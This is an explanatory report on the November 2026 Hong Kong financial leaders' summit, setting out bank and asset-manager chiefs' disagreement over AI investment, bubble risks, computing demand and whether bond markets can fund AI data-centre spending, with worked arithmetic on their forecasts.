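# The disagreement over AI valuations at the Hong Kong financial leaders' summit, November 2026

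## The Hong Kong summit and the AI market in November 2026

On 3 November 2026, at a conference in Hong Kong, the heads of several of the world's largest financial firms disagreed about the boom in artificial intelligence (AI) investment. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley and Jon Gray of Blackstone expected the investment to keep growing and investors to keep paying for it. Emmanuel Roman of Pimco warned that AI companies might ask for more money than capital markets can reasonably supply, and John Connaughton of Bain Capital said that AI contained a bubble that might eventually burst. Most of these remarks come from two news reports published that day, AsiaOne's *Big-ticket tech deals need to keep pace with AI boom* (2026) and *华尔街巨头激辩AI泡沫，融资热潮暗藏多重风险！* (2026) from 金融界, a financial news site in mainland China.

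### The summit

The conference was the Global Financial Leaders' Investment Summit. Its host, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), supervises the city's banks, keeps its currency stable and invests its official reserves. HKMA's *Global Financial Leaders' Investment Summit* lists one summit a year from 2022 to 2025, so the 2026 meeting was the fifth. The first drew just over 200 people, and the fourth about 300.

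The fifth summit ran from 2 to 4 November under the theme "Rethinking the Playbook". It opened on Monday with a dinner at The Henderson, an office tower in the business district. The main summit followed on Tuesday at the Four Seasons Hotel, where 예 (2026) covered it for a South Korean newspaper in *월가 수장들, 기업 실적·AI 수요에 기대..."아시아 투자 기회 주목*. On Wednesday the HKMA closed the programme with an invitation-only forum for investors, run jointly with the Hong Kong Academy of Finance and the Securities and Futures Commission, the city's markets regulator.

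About 280 people attended, roughly 120 of them chairs or chief executives of their groups, according to HKMA figures in EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Summit Draws About 280 Finance Leaders Before Investor Forum* (2026). The city's government gave the same numbers for the Tuesday. 信報財經新聞's *投資峰會丨為期三天峰會吸引逾300位與會者* (2026) reports more than 300 people, including more than 100 chairs or chief executives, across all three days. The guests came from banks, insurers, hedge funds, private equity firms and large asset owners, so they included both sellers and buyers of investments.

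AI came up on all three days, though the discussion was not always about prices. At the Monday dinner, the venture investor Neil Shen chaired a conversation about AI and robotics with the founder of the Chinese AI model developer Moonshot AI and a co-founder of the robot maker AgiBot (信報財經新聞, *國際金融領袖投資峰會歡迎晚宴 科技為善專題對談*, 2026). On Tuesday, Hong Kong's leader, John Lee, told the audience that AI was rewriting the rules of global finance. Bill Winters, chief executive of the bank Standard Chartered, spoke about employees' fears of automation. Wednesday's forum covered the use of AI to manage portfolios and assess risk.

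Pick and Solomon appeared together in a Tuesday session on the outlook for markets, joined by an official from the HKMA office that invests the city's reserves. Summing up the day's mood for reporters, Paul Chan, Hong Kong's financial secretary, said people liked AI's long-term potential but wondered whether the enormous spending would produce returns, according to the city's Information Services Department in *投資峰會匯聚國際金融領袖* (2026). Zhang Lei, founder of the Asian investment firm Hillhouse, was blunter. "AI has to have some productivity," he said in Xinhua's *Investors see bright prospects for AI applications in China* (2026), which describes investors as having reached the "show me the money" phase.

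### The speakers

The disagreement consists almost entirely of remarks by ten executives. The table gives each speaker's position and their firm's line of business, because the differences between these businesses matter later in the report.

| Speaker | Post | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| David Solomon | Chairman and chief executive, Goldman Sachs | Investment bank |
| Ted Pick | Chairman and chief executive, Morgan Stanley | Investment bank |
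| Jon Gray | President, Blackstone | Runs private equity, property and credit funds |
| Daniel Pinto | Vice chairman, JPMorgan | Bank with a large investment banking arm |
| Peng Zhao | Chief executive, Citadel Securities | Market maker: stands ready to buy and sell securities all day |
| Emmanuel Roman | Chief executive, Pimco | Asset manager, mainly in bonds |
| John Connaughton | Chair, Bain Capital | Private equity firm |
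| Jenny Johnson | Chief executive, Franklin Templeton | Asset manager |
| Jody Jonsson | Executive, Capital Group | Asset manager |
| Howard Marks | Co-chairman, Oaktree Capital | Asset manager, mainly in corporate debt |

An investment bank earns fees by arranging share sales, bond sales and mergers. An asset manager invests clients' money in shares, bonds or other assets. A private equity firm also uses investors' money, but it buys stakes in companies, often whole companies, and sells them some years later.

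Bain Capital belongs in that last group, although 金融界 lists Connaughton among the big asset managers who gave warnings. The same article puts Gray under a heading about Wall Street's investment banks, but Blackstone is not an investment bank, and its business is much closer to Bain's than to Goldman's. The division between cautious asset managers and optimistic banks therefore depends partly on how a reporter labels these two firms.

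### The market that week

A share is a part-ownership of a company, and a bond is a loan to a company or government that investors can trade. An index tracks the prices of a group of shares. The most important index here was the Nasdaq 100, which follows a hundred large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, many of them in technology. By 3 November it had fallen more than 10% from its earlier high, 金融界 reported. Investors call a fall of at least 10% from a recent high a correction, whether prices recover the next month or keep falling.

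It is less clear how far the trouble reached beyond technology. Pick saw early signs that US markets as a whole were nearing a correction, with most shares in the major indices down by almost 10%. EconoTimes reported that the S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies, was only about 3% below its peak, but that some 60% of its members were in a bear market, which usually means a fall of 20% or more. These figures are hard to reconcile. The S&P 500 gives bigger companies more weight, so a few giants can hold it up while most of its members fall, but those giants are largely the same technology companies that dominate the Nasdaq 100. The figures may refer to different days. They all show that many shares had dropped, and AsiaOne linked the recent selling of technology shares to worry about AI spending.

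That spending was on course to pass $730 billion in 2026, up from about $700 billion, which looks like an earlier forecast for the same year. Much of it is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are the usual examples, and the rating firm S&P now includes SpaceX. S&P expects the largest hyperscalers to spend more than $7 trillion between 2025 and 2030.

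Rich companies turn to outside investors for such sums because their spending can exceed the cash they generate. A company might, for example, collect $100 billion in a year from its operations, after paying staff, suppliers and taxes, and spend $120 billion on data centres. Its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, would be minus $20 billion. It could still report a healthy profit, because accountants spread the cost of a building or a chip over the years of its use. But it would have to pay the builders and chipmakers straight away, and the missing $20 billion would have to come from savings, lenders or the sale of new shares.

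In the autumn of 2026 technology companies were using all of these sources. Alphabet, Google's parent, sold €6 billion of bonds the day before the main summit. Oracle, Meta and Microsoft had planned bond sales worth billions of dollars. In the previous week Blackstone and three banks had agreed to provide $63 billion to buy chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. AsiaOne counts this among the largest debt deals of the AI build-out.

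Share sales were just as large. SpaceX's first public share sale, in June, came to $86.2 billion, and Anthropic was preparing its own. Gray also mentioned Meta, Google and Oracle "raising equity" (selling new shares), though EconoTimes describes those sales as possible, not completed. Banks underwrite such deals for a fee, arranging the sale and finding buyers. Technology companies in Asia and the Pacific raised $125.8 billion in the first nine months of the year, up from $36 billion in the same period of 2025. *综述：国际金融界人士认为香港作为国际金融中心持续闪耀* (刘 and 郑, 2026) reports that companies of all kinds raised more than $50 billion through first listings in Hong Kong over those nine months.

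Solomon spoke of a technology supercycle, a long period of investment driven by one major technology. Pick worried about crowding out, in which heavy borrowing by one group raises the cost of borrowing for everyone else, so that a sound company with no connection to AI struggles to pay for a new factory. Marks called AI a crowded trade, meaning that so many investors hold it that a large number may try to sell at once, which endangers everyone holding it.

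### Four meanings of "bubble"

A valuation is the market price of a whole company, and investors often compare it with the company's yearly sales or profits. A bubble here means prices or investment far above what later profits can justify, followed by a fall. Because the definition includes the fall, nobody can be certain of a bubble while it lasts. The definition also covers at least four different complaints, and people who call AI a bubble do not always specify which they mean.

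One is that AI systems will turn out to be less useful than their buyers hoped, leaving data centres half empty. Many people outside finance probably understand the word this way, but none of the warnings reported from Hong Kong depended on it. Zhao said that investors had not suddenly turned "bearish", or pessimistic, about what AI can accomplish, but had realised how little anyone can know about its future revenue, at a time when the sums at stake had become huge.

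Another complaint, and the one Roman raised, is that AI is getting too much financing. This could be true even if AI works as promised, since lenders might back more data centres than customers will pay for, or agree to terms that borrowers can meet only while interest rates stay low. Roman thought some of the financing arrangements might not survive a downturn.

The profits may also be real but late. Jonsson pointed to a gap between how fast AI companies expect customers to adopt the technology and how fast customers are adopting it. A delay is harder on companies that build with borrowed money than on those that use their own savings, because borrowers owe interest while they wait for customers.

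The last complaint is that share prices are too high, which can be true even when the business is good. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and investors value it at $500 billion because they expect it to earn $50 billion by 2030. If it earns only $25 billion by then, and investors pay ten times yearly profit for such a company, it will be worth $250 billion. Its shareholders will have lost half their money even though profit more than doubled. Connaughton raised a similar doubt, saying that some AI companies already had very high valuations and that the real question was whether they could ever produce returns to match.

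Pinto accepted some of these complaints but not all of them. The JPMorgan vice chairman was "bullish" (optimistic) about AI, which rules out the first complaint. But Pinto made the third, expecting revenue and earnings to climb along a "slow curve", less steeply than share prices implied. This led Pinto to the fourth, that AI shares could suffer a correction. These remarks don't show whether Pinto thought too much money was going into data centres.

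Lenders and shareholders also face different risks. A bondholder is owed fixed payments and may lose nothing when the company's share price halves, as long as the company keeps paying. A shareholder is owed no fixed payments and can lose heavily even if the company never misses a payment on its debt. This may help explain why Roman, whose firm mainly buys bonds, talked about financing that might fail, while Connaughton, whose firm buys stakes in companies, talked about valuations.

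## The case for continued growth

Solomon, Pick and Gray expected companies to keep spending heavily on AI for years. They also expected the spending to pay off, which is a stronger claim, because companies can build for a long time before finding out they have built too much.

None of them made a formal argument, but their remarks together form one with four premises. Customers want more computing power than the industry can supply. AI is the biggest technological change since the internet, and it is still at an early stage. It will make people and companies more productive. Some projects will fail, but failures are normal in a change of this size and won't stop it.

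### Demand for computing power

Gray relied mostly on the shortage of computing power. "Now you're in an environment where the demand's running well ahead of supply," he said in AsiaOne's report, and called this a source of comfort. He argued in 东方财富网's *黑石总裁JonGray：对AI基础设施赛道信心十足 算力需求远超供给* (2026) that companies in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s built their networks and then waited for customers, whereas AI's customers have arrived before the data centres.

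Gray had been saying this for at least two months. In September he said that nobody was building a one-gigawatt data centre on speculation (The Brussels Times, *AI investments are anything but a bubble, says Blackstone boss*, 2026). (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) In October the investor Ken Griffin called AI a bubble. Gray replied a few days later that AI builders were hoping to keep up with demand, whereas in a bubble they would be hoping for demand to appear. His example was Ode, an AI consulting company that Blackstone had founded with Anthropic and that could not keep up with its clients' requests (钛媒体, *黑石总裁反驳人工智能泡沫论，称需求呈“抛物线式”增长*, 2026). Those requests suggest that companies want to use AI, though they may also suggest that many haven't yet worked out how.

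Gray's most specific evidence in Hong Kong was that the companies Blackstone invests in had increased their spending on AI models about twenty-fold in a year. He attributed the rise to the money they were already making by using AI to produce content, deal with customers and write code. This is better evidence than a hyperscaler's building plans, because these companies are buying AI to use it. But a twenty-fold rise is hard to interpret without the starting amount. A company with $1 billion of yearly sales that spent $100,000 on AI models last year would now be spending $2 million, or 0.2% of its sales. Such growth also can't last, because two more years of it would raise that company's spending to $800 million, or 80% of its current sales.

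On the supply side, Gray said it had become harder for builders to obtain sites, planning permission, chips, electricity and the large sums of money they need. The Brussels Times reports that New York State began a one-year halt in July on permits for new large data centres, and that the governor of Texas paused two projects to review their use of water and energy. It also reports that manufacturers can't make enough turbines for the power plants that data centres need. Pick also mentioned local opposition to data centres.

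Obstacles like these make the shortage believable, but they also weaken the conclusion Gray draws from it. If permits and turbines limit supply, customers can face a shortage even when their demand is growing at an ordinary pace. Some of the obstacles are also temporary.

Prices, order backlogs and utilisation would be a better test of scarcity, but the three executives gave no figures for any of them in their reported remarks. If computing power is scarce, the hourly rent for a given chip should hold steady or rise, even after faster chips come out. Suppliers should have long order backlogs, although a customer who fears a shortage may order from two suppliers and later cancel one order. Utilisation, the share of installed capacity in use, should be near its practical limit, but a company can also keep its chips busy by selling AI services at a loss. The most convincing sign would therefore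 be customers who keep buying at prices that cover the full cost of the service. Solomon came closest to claiming this when he said that demand far exceeded supply and that the hyperscalers' short-term returns on computing power were very attractive, according to 中新经纬's *美股是否会迎来更大范围调整，华尔街大佬最新发声* (2026), which gives no rate of return.

### Whether the demand will last

Even if computing power is scarce today, it may not be in five years. Data centres take years to plan and build, so a company that builds one in response to a shortage is betting on what the market will be like when the centre opens.

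Suppose customers want 120 units of computing power and only 100 exist. Rents rise, and several companies separately decide to build. Together they add 60 units, which open four years later. If demand has grown to 150 units by then, ten units sit idle and rents fall. This happens even though the original shortage was real and demand never dropped, because the companies all responded to the same rise in rents.

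Gray would presumably point to Blackstone's contracts. The firm's partners in AI infrastructure are mostly leading hyperscalers, worth $2.5 trillion each on average, and they sign contracts for 15 to 20 years. These figures come from 金融界's *黑石总裁兼首席运营官Jon Gray称，黑石所投企业AI模型相关支出过去一年增20倍，算力需求远超供给* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, so they should be treated with some caution. If they are right, Blackstone has good reason to feel safe, because its very rich tenants owe rent regardless of demand from their own customers.

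But a contract of this kind only moves the risk from the building's owner to the hyperscaler, which has to guess how much computing power the world will want in 2031. The hyperscaler may have passed part of that risk on to an AI developer, which is counting on companies like the ones in Blackstone's funds to keep raising their spending. Even if Gray is right that nobody builds a giant data centre without a tenant, the tenant may still be speculating on future demand.

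According to 中新经纬, Goldman chief Solomon thought it hard to predict what AI applications would look like three to ten years from now. This is a significant concession, because those applications will use the computing power, and the period covers most of the working life of the first chips in a data centre started today. Zhao, who was less optimistic, made the same point in remarking how little anyone can know about AI's future revenue.

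There are two reasonable replies to the objection. The shortage of permits and turbines slows all the builders at once, so a sudden glut is less likely than it was in telecoms. And if computing power becomes cheaper, people may find uses for it that don't make sense at today's prices. The second reply is a reason to expect continued demand for computing power, but not necessarily good returns for investors, who would be selling more of it for less.

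### An early stage

Morgan Stanley CEO Pick responded to doubts about whether the hyperscalers' spending will turn into profit by comparing the AI boom to a baseball game in the second of nine innings. According to 财联社's *大摩CEO：未来十年AI资本支出或高达15万亿美元！* (2026), he was not troubled by these doubts because he sees today's construction and equipment purchases as only the beginning of a long cycle.

The second-inning metaphor fits Pick's numbers fairly well. Pick expected AI capital expenditure to total $10–15 trillion and said that companies had already committed or spent $2–3 trillion. That is between 13% and 30% of the total, and a game in its second inning is between 11% and 22% complete. However, the fraction depends on the forecast. If companies stop at $4 trillion, they are already at least halfway through. Calling this an early stage therefore presupposes that spending will continue, and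 can't also be evidence for that prediction.

There are independent reasons to expect more spending. AsiaOne reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all signalled that they won't slow down. Morgan Stanley's *Thoughts on the Market* had earlier argued that some of the world's largest and most profitable companies regard AI as the most important technology of the next decade, and are therefore more willing to keep investing while returns remain uncertain. This is a plausible account of the companies' behaviour, but it is less reassuring about whether they will earn the money back, because it explains why they would keep spending even without good news.

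Pick and his bank have held this view for some time. "We're a tiny fraction of the way through a massive investment cycle," the Morgan Stanley analyst Katy Huberty said in the bank's *As AI Proliferates, What Comes Next?*, which estimated that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $3 trillion over three years.

Solomon's version of the argument, the technology supercycle, has a longer horizon and fewer numbers. Over the next five to ten years, Solomon expected companies to use AI throughout their operations and become more productive, and investors to keep financing the equipment this requires. Solomon also spoke of speed bumps that might change the short-term momentum, so the forecast is compatible with almost any year of falling prices, and with the market of November 2026. An observer would have to test it by checking whether companies become more productive.

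A supercycle also does not require spending to rise every year. Three weeks before the summit, Pick had described Morgan Stanley as doubly overweight in the AI build-out, an investors' term for holding far more of something than its share of the market. But in the same remarks he warned that growth in AI spending would start to slow, and 东方财富网's *摩根士丹利CEO对AI建设“双倍超配” 预计行业年支出或维持1万亿美元* (2026) reports that the industry's spending may hold at about $1 trillion a year. That would be one more rise, of 37% from the $730 billion expected for 2026, followed by a plateau. Gray also thought the rising cost of capital and the current scepticism would slow the pace, though the trend was still towards more investment.

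### Pick's estimates

Pick was the only one of the three to put figures on the whole case. The main ones, as several outlets reported them, are these:

| Estimate | Pick's figure |
|---|---|
| Yearly capital expenditure by hyperscalers | $800 billion to $1 trillion, for 7 to 12 years |
| Total AI capital expenditure | $10–15 trillion over about ten years |
| Already committed or spent | $2–3 trillion |
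| Extra growth in the US economy | 50–70 basis points a year |

Pick expected AI to add 50 to 70 basis points (0.5 to 0.7 percentage points) to US growth each year, after inflation. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, it would grow by 2.5–2.7%.

Both 财联社 and 信報's *投資峰會丨大摩CEO料未來十年AI資本支出達117萬億* spread the total over ten years, while 财闻's *大摩：AI是自互联网以来科技进步之最 未来十年AI资本开支或高达15万亿美元* (2026) spreads it over seven to twelve. At $1 trillion a year, spending would reach $10 trillion in ten years, the bottom of Pick's range, and only $12 trillion in twelve. To reach $15 trillion, the hyperscalers would have to spend more than Pick expected, or other companies would have to supply the rest.

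They may well spend more. S&P's forecast of over $7 trillion covers just six companies from 2025 to 2030. Even if those companies had spent $730 billion in each of the first two years, they would need to average nearly $1.4 trillion a year in the remaining four to reach that total. UBS's *Messages in Focus Invest in transformational innovation* quotes a projection by Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, that worldwide spending on AI data centres will reach $3–4 trillion a year by 2030. Pick's $1 trillion is low compared with these forecasts.

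Pick also compared the $15 trillion total with the market value of the S&P 500, about $70 trillion. The total is a little over a fifth of that, which gives a sense of scale but doesn't help to decide whether the spending is wise. The natural way to judge that is to compare the spending with the extra growth.

If the US economy produces $31 trillion a year and has no other growth, an extra 0.5% is worth $155 billion in the first year. In the second year the economy keeps that gain and grows by another 0.5%, so output is about $310 billion higher than it would have been. By year ten it is $1.55 trillion higher. The gains over the ten years add up to 55 times the first year's gain (1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to 10), or about $8.5 trillion. At 0.7%, they add up to about $11.9 trillion.

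| Year | Extra output that year | Extra output so far | Spending so far, at $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.16–0.22 trillion | $0.16–0.22 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 5 | $0.8–1.1 trillion | $2.3–3.3 trillion | $5 trillion |
| 10 | $1.6–2.2 trillion | $8.5–11.9 trillion | $10 trillion |

Over the decade, the extra output and the spending are about the same size. With Pick's highest growth and lowest spending figures, the extra output exceeds the spending by $2 trillion. With the lowest growth and highest spending, it covers only 57% of the spending. Adding ordinary growth of 2% a year raises the extra output to roughly $9.8–13.7 trillion, which strengthens the case but doesn't settle it.

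The result assumes that Pick's estimate means faster growth every year, as 财联社 reports it. 财闻 omits "a year", so its wording could describe a one-time gain that leaves the economy 0.5–0.7% larger, with growth then continuing as before. Even if the whole gain came immediately, it would be worth only $1.6–2.2 trillion over ten years, and the spending would look very hard to justify. The faster rate is the better reading because two other outlets also report a yearly gain.

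The calculation leaves out several things, and the largest favours Pick's case. If the gains last beyond year ten, the US economy will keep producing $1.6–2.2 trillion more each year than it otherwise would have, and within a few more years the total extra output will exceed even $15 trillion. But sustaining the gains may require more spending, because companies would have to keep replacing chips as they wear out or become obsolete.

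The calculation also compares worldwide spending with American growth alone. Hyperscalers build data centres and serve customers in many countries, and the United States produces only about a quarter of the world's output. If AI added a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth in the rest of the world, it would generate about another $5 trillion over the decade.

However, some of the extra output might be the spending itself, because national accounts count a new data centre as output in the year a company builds it. Pick attributed the extra growth to productivity, which ought to exclude construction, but anyone who checks the forecast against actual growth will have to separate productivity gains from construction.

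AI could greatly benefit the US economy and still be a poor investment, because investors will receive only part of the extra output as profit. The rest will go to workers as wages, to governments as tax, and to customers as better services for the same money. Suppose that AI's investors capture a third, a share chosen only for illustration. They would have $2.8–4 trillion after ten years, against $10–15 trillion of spending. Even at the favourable end of both of Pick's ranges, they would need about eight more years to recover their $10 trillion, not counting interest or the cost of replacing chips.

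UBS forecasts that worldwide AI revenue will grow by 41% a year to $2.6 trillion in 2030. That is more than twice Pick's figure for yearly spending, but less than Nvidia's projection for spending in 2030. The forecast is also for revenue rather than profit, and if it includes chips and computing power that AI companies sell to one another, part of it is those companies' own spending.

### Productivity

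That calculation depends entirely on the extra half a percentage point or so of growth. Pick, Solomon and Gray all expected AI to raise productivity, but they had different things in mind.

Gray was talking about companies that, by Gray's account, already profit from using AI, whereas Solomon was talking mainly about the future. In September, Solomon, the Goldman chief, predicted a surge in productivity and faster US growth over five to ten years as AI spread through companies and the wider economy (钛媒体, *高盛集团CEO：AI应用将显著提高生产力，未来5-10年美经济增速将更高*). In Hong Kong, Solomon added that AI would make it much cheaper to start and equip a small business. Pick expected the benefits to spread well beyond a few technology giants. They would have to, because a handful of companies could not easily supply 0.5% of the whole economy through their own efficiency.

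None of the three cited a measured rise in productivity, either for the economy or for a group of companies. Gray's twenty-fold increase measures what companies pay for AI, not what they produce with it. It suggests that their managers expect a benefit, and perhaps that they have seen one. Better evidence would compare how much similar companies produce per hour of work with and without AI, or follow the same companies before and after they adopt it. An effect will take longer to identify in national statistics. Growth varies by more than half a percentage point from year to year for many reasons, so it would take several years of strong growth to distinguish Pick's effect from chance.

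Morgan Stanley was optimistic overall in its outlook for 2026, but warned that the debt behind AI investment could become a serious risk to markets if the investment failed to produce real productivity gains, according to Deep News' *Key 2026 Risk is "AI Capital Boom Fails to Boost Productivity"* (2025).

The timing of the extra growth matters almost as much as its size. Solomon remarked that technology often develops faster than companies and people can adapt to it, and Jonsson similarly complained about slow adoption. If the extra growth is as large as Pick said but begins only in year four, the gain over the decade falls by about half, from $8.5–11.9 trillion to $4.3–6.1 trillion. That three-year delay would reduce the gain by more than the difference between using Pick's high and low estimates of growth. The spending can't be delayed in the same way, because the data centres have to exist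 before anyone can use them.

### Failures along the way

All three executives expected some AI investments to fail. "But things will go wrong too, and we'll get things wrong," Solomon said, advising investors to keep a balanced and diversified view. Pick expected some projects to collapse because of badly designed financing, and described this as a stage innovation has to pass through. Gray had said in September that not every company would succeed or justify its valuation, but that AI's overall effect would exceed expectations.

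History broadly supports the case for continued growth, since a technology can flourish while many of the companies that first sold it disappear. But it is hard to know which failures are normal. Suppose an investor has stakes in ten AI projects, each with a one-in-five chance of failing. If they fail for reasons of their own, such as bad management or a poor site, the investor can expect to lose about two and earn returns from the other eight. But if the one-in-five chance is that demand for AI disappoints everywhere, the investor will probably lose either none or all ten. Diversifying among AI projects protects against individual failures but hardly at all against weak demand across the industry.

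Owning the whole US stock market is only a partial remedy. Solomon himself pointed out that ten companies accounted for 65% of the S&P 500's earnings growth.

Pick thought that the market might still need some event to settle it before a year-end rally, but that it had already gone through some hidden adjustment. More than 60% of the shares in the Russell 3000, a broad US index, had dropped 20% from their highs, and 85% of those in the S&P 500 had dropped 10%. (EconoTimes gives a figure of 60% for the S&P 500, which may belong to the Russell 3000.) Solomon still sounded confident a week later. 东方财富网's *高盛CEO：AI基建融资需求依旧旺盛 市场整体环境仍然有利Anthropic上市* (2026) reports that the Goldman chief described the swings as repricing and said investors still had a strong appetite for AI infrastructure. His remarks are evidence about the supply of money, but they don't show whether customers want the computing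 power.

### The risk of underestimating AI

Gray accepted that some scepticism was healthy but, according to 金融界, argued that underestimating AI was also a risk. Investors might miss how much it would raise productivity and change the behaviour of companies and consumers.

The debate is mostly about losses, but an investor who stays out of AI because of the bubble talk has also made an expensive mistake if AI goes on to transform the economy. Investing too little may be worse for a company that sells computing power, because customers it can't serve will go to a competitor and may not come back. 财联社 reports that supporters of the spending argue that computing power has become a basic input to production, and that only companies that build early will secure an advantage.

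But when many companies act on that fear, they can produce the glut that the sceptics predict. If three companies correctly expect the world to need 100 new data centres, and each builds 50 because it fears getting less than half the market, they will build 150 in total. A third of the buildings will then have no customers, even though none of the companies overestimated demand.

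## Whether investors can supply the money AI companies need

Even if customers want as much computing power as Gray expects, investors have to pay for the data centres before the rent comes in. Emmanuel Roman of Pimco, who spoke in the same session as Gray, gave the most specific warning of the day. He doubted that investors could keep funding data centres on the scale the industry wants.

### Roman's argument

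Roman started from a forecast that AI companies will need to raise about $2 trillion a year for capital expenditure, or about $10 trillion over five years. 钛媒体's *PIMCO首席执行官：与AI相关的融资规模未来五年可能增至约10万亿美元，达到过度水平* (2026) reports that he compared this with a US bond market of about $12 trillion and concluded that the sum would eventually become too large. 王 (2026), who covered the session for the Chinese business magazine Caixin in *华尔街资管巨头：AI融资或走向过量 警惕转折下行*, quotes a few of his original English words. Roman said there is always a point at which financing becomes "too much", and then some things are "going to break".

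Roman said three events might cause this: a further rise in US interest rates, a wider war in the Middle East, and a financial crisis in the eurozone. None of them depends on demand for AI, so Gray's evidence of a shortage doesn't address the warning.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 6% to build a data centre, which earns $700 million a year before interest. The interest is $600 million a year, so the company makes a profit of $100 million. Five years later it has to replace the loan, and lenders now want 8%. The interest rises to $800 million and the company loses $100 million a year, although its tenant has paid the rent every month.

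A wider war could have a similar effect by raising energy prices, which would make data centres more expensive to run and might push up inflation and interest rates. In a separate session, Pick called energy shocks the greatest danger to share prices. A eurozone crisis would hurt the European banks and funds that buy the technology companies' euro bonds.

AsiaOne reports that Roman also called AI financing deals attractive and expected Pimco to do more of them. This is consistent with the warning, because when many companies want to borrow at once, they have to offer lenders better terms, so the period before "too much" can be a good time to lend. On 25 November Pimco said the AI boom was also making the US economy more vulnerable to shocks, according to 财联社's *Pimco称AI带来的颠覆性风险提升债券吸引力* (2026). It recommended US government bonds and other high-quality bonds, which are the kind of investment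 it sells.

Debt can grow too large in any industry, so the argument depends on whether $10 trillion is a realistic forecast and whether it is large compared with what investors can lend.

### What the $10 trillion counts

Roman's $12 trillion probably refers to corporate bonds. It can't be the whole US bond market, because the federal government alone owes investors more than twice that much. Corporate bonds are the better comparison in one respect, since the technology companies sell their bonds to the same buyers. But many of those buyers can also switch between government and corporate bonds, and the $10 trillion would be much smaller compared with all US bonds.

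US companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, 29.8% more than a year earlier. These figures come from the trade association SIFMA and are quoted in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* by Matt Brill, who manages corporate bonds at the asset manager Invesco (Brill, 2026). At that pace, sales for the full year would be about $2.85 trillion, and Roman's $2 trillion a year would equal 70% of that. Much of the $2.85 trillion only replaces old debt. A company that repays a $1 billion bond by selling another adds $1 billion to the year's sales without owing any more than before.

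Reports differ on whether Roman meant debt alone. 钛媒体 and Caixin use a Chinese word for financing in general, which can include share sales. A news flash from 新浪财经 (2026) reports that Roman predicted $10 trillion of demand for debt. The comparison with the bond market supports the debt-only reading, but the broader one is easier to reconcile with other estimates.

One of these comes from Klaas Knot, a former head of the Dutch central bank, who said at a conference in Shanghai in October that debt funds about a third of AI investment. He thought the true share was probably higher, because companies also make commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets and that regulators struggle to monitor (证券时报, *全球AI投资热背后风险多大？全球金融家，最新研判*, 2026). The table applies Knot's one-third share to both versions of Roman's forecast. Its last column is calculated as if all of the debt were US corporate bonds,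 which exaggerates the pressure on that market.

| If Roman's $10 trillion is | AI debt per year | All AI investment per year | US corporate bonds after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI investment | $0.67 trillion | $2 trillion | $15.3 trillion |
| Debt alone | $2 trillion | $6 trillion | $22 trillion |

In the first case, the corporate bond market would grow by 5% a year even if no other company increased its borrowing, and investors could probably fund that. In the second, it would grow by 13% a year. But if companies borrow a third of what they invest, the second case requires $6 trillion of AI investment a year, well above even Nvidia's projection of $3–4 trillion in 2030. If they invested less, they would have to borrow much more than a third of it for debt to reach $2 trillion a year.

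Actual borrowing is still far below either figure. Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to sell a record $420 billion of debt in 2027, up 60% from its estimate for 2026, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). That implies about $260 billion for 2026. By Brill's figures, they had sold $229 billion by late November: about $99 billion for Amazon, $80 billion for Alphabet, $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle, and none for Microsoft. These totals omit smaller borrowers and the money that hyperscalers raise through separate companies, but Roman's $2 trillion is nearly five times Goldman's forecast for 2027. Brill also thinks the hyperscalers' need to borrow could start to fall in 2028, when their free cash flow recovers, whereas Roman forecasts five years of heavy fundraising.

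Pick forecast $10–15 trillion of capital expenditure over about ten years, while Roman forecast $10 trillion of financing over five, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If a company spends $100 billion on data centres, pays $60 billion from its own earnings and borrows the rest, its capital expenditure is $100 billion and its financing is $40 billion.

Financing can also exceed capital expenditure. An AI developer might sell $10 billion of shares and use the money to rent a data centre that its owner built with a $10 billion loan. Investors would then have supplied $20 billion for $10 billion of capital expenditure. Money raised to replace old loans or cover losses also adds to financing without adding to capital expenditure.

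Spread evenly, Pick's forecast comes to $1–1.5 trillion a year, less than Roman's $2 trillion. So even if Roman, Pimco's chief executive, was counting all AI investment, he expected faster spending than Pick did. The two disagreed less about how much AI companies want to spend than about whether investors will be comfortable with the total.

### Existing wealth and new lending

Goldman chief Solomon was confident that investors would supply the money. Discussing the year's giant share sales, he said that the world's listed shares are worth $160 trillion, that the markets for government debt and other bonds are even larger, and that money market accounts hold tens of trillions of dollars in cash and similar assets. Good companies with a good story would therefore find enough capital at reasonable valuations, 中新经纬 reports. By these figures, Roman's $10 trillion is about 6% of the value of the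 world's shares, and at most 3% of shares and bonds together.

However, the $160 trillion is the price of shares that people already own. Suppose a pension fund sells $1 billion of shares and buys new Alphabet bonds with the proceeds. Alphabet has $1 billion to spend, but whoever bought the shares has $1 billion less to lend to anybody else. Similarly, the funds behind money market accounts have already lent most of the cash for short periods, largely to governments and banks. If savers withdraw it to buy AI bonds, someone else has to make those loans.

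New lending has to come from income that people haven't spent. The size of existing wealth still helps Solomon's case, because wealth produces income. If $160 trillion of bonds paid an illustrative 3% a year, their owners would receive $4.8 trillion a year, more than twice Roman's $2 trillion. Governments with large deficits will want a lot of that money, and pensioners will spend some of it, but the world seems unlikely to lack the savings AI companies need.

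But the owners of those savings may not want to lend them to AI companies. Many funds limit how much they hold in a single company or industry. If a $100 billion bond fund may put at most 3% of its money into one company, it can buy no more than $3 billion of Alphabet's bonds, even if its manager has more cash to invest and thinks highly of Alphabet. The limit protects the fund's clients if the manager is wrong about the company.

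Reuters reported in September that the amount and unpredictability of hyperscalers' borrowing were leading fund managers to rethink their limits and demand extra yield, though they weren't worried about repayment. Loren Moran of Wellington Management, an asset manager, said that investors still had cash but that many preferred to put it elsewhere. Bonds from drug companies and insurers were selling easily with little or no extra yield, but in August Alphabet had to offer a large concession, or extra yield to attract buyers to a new bond.

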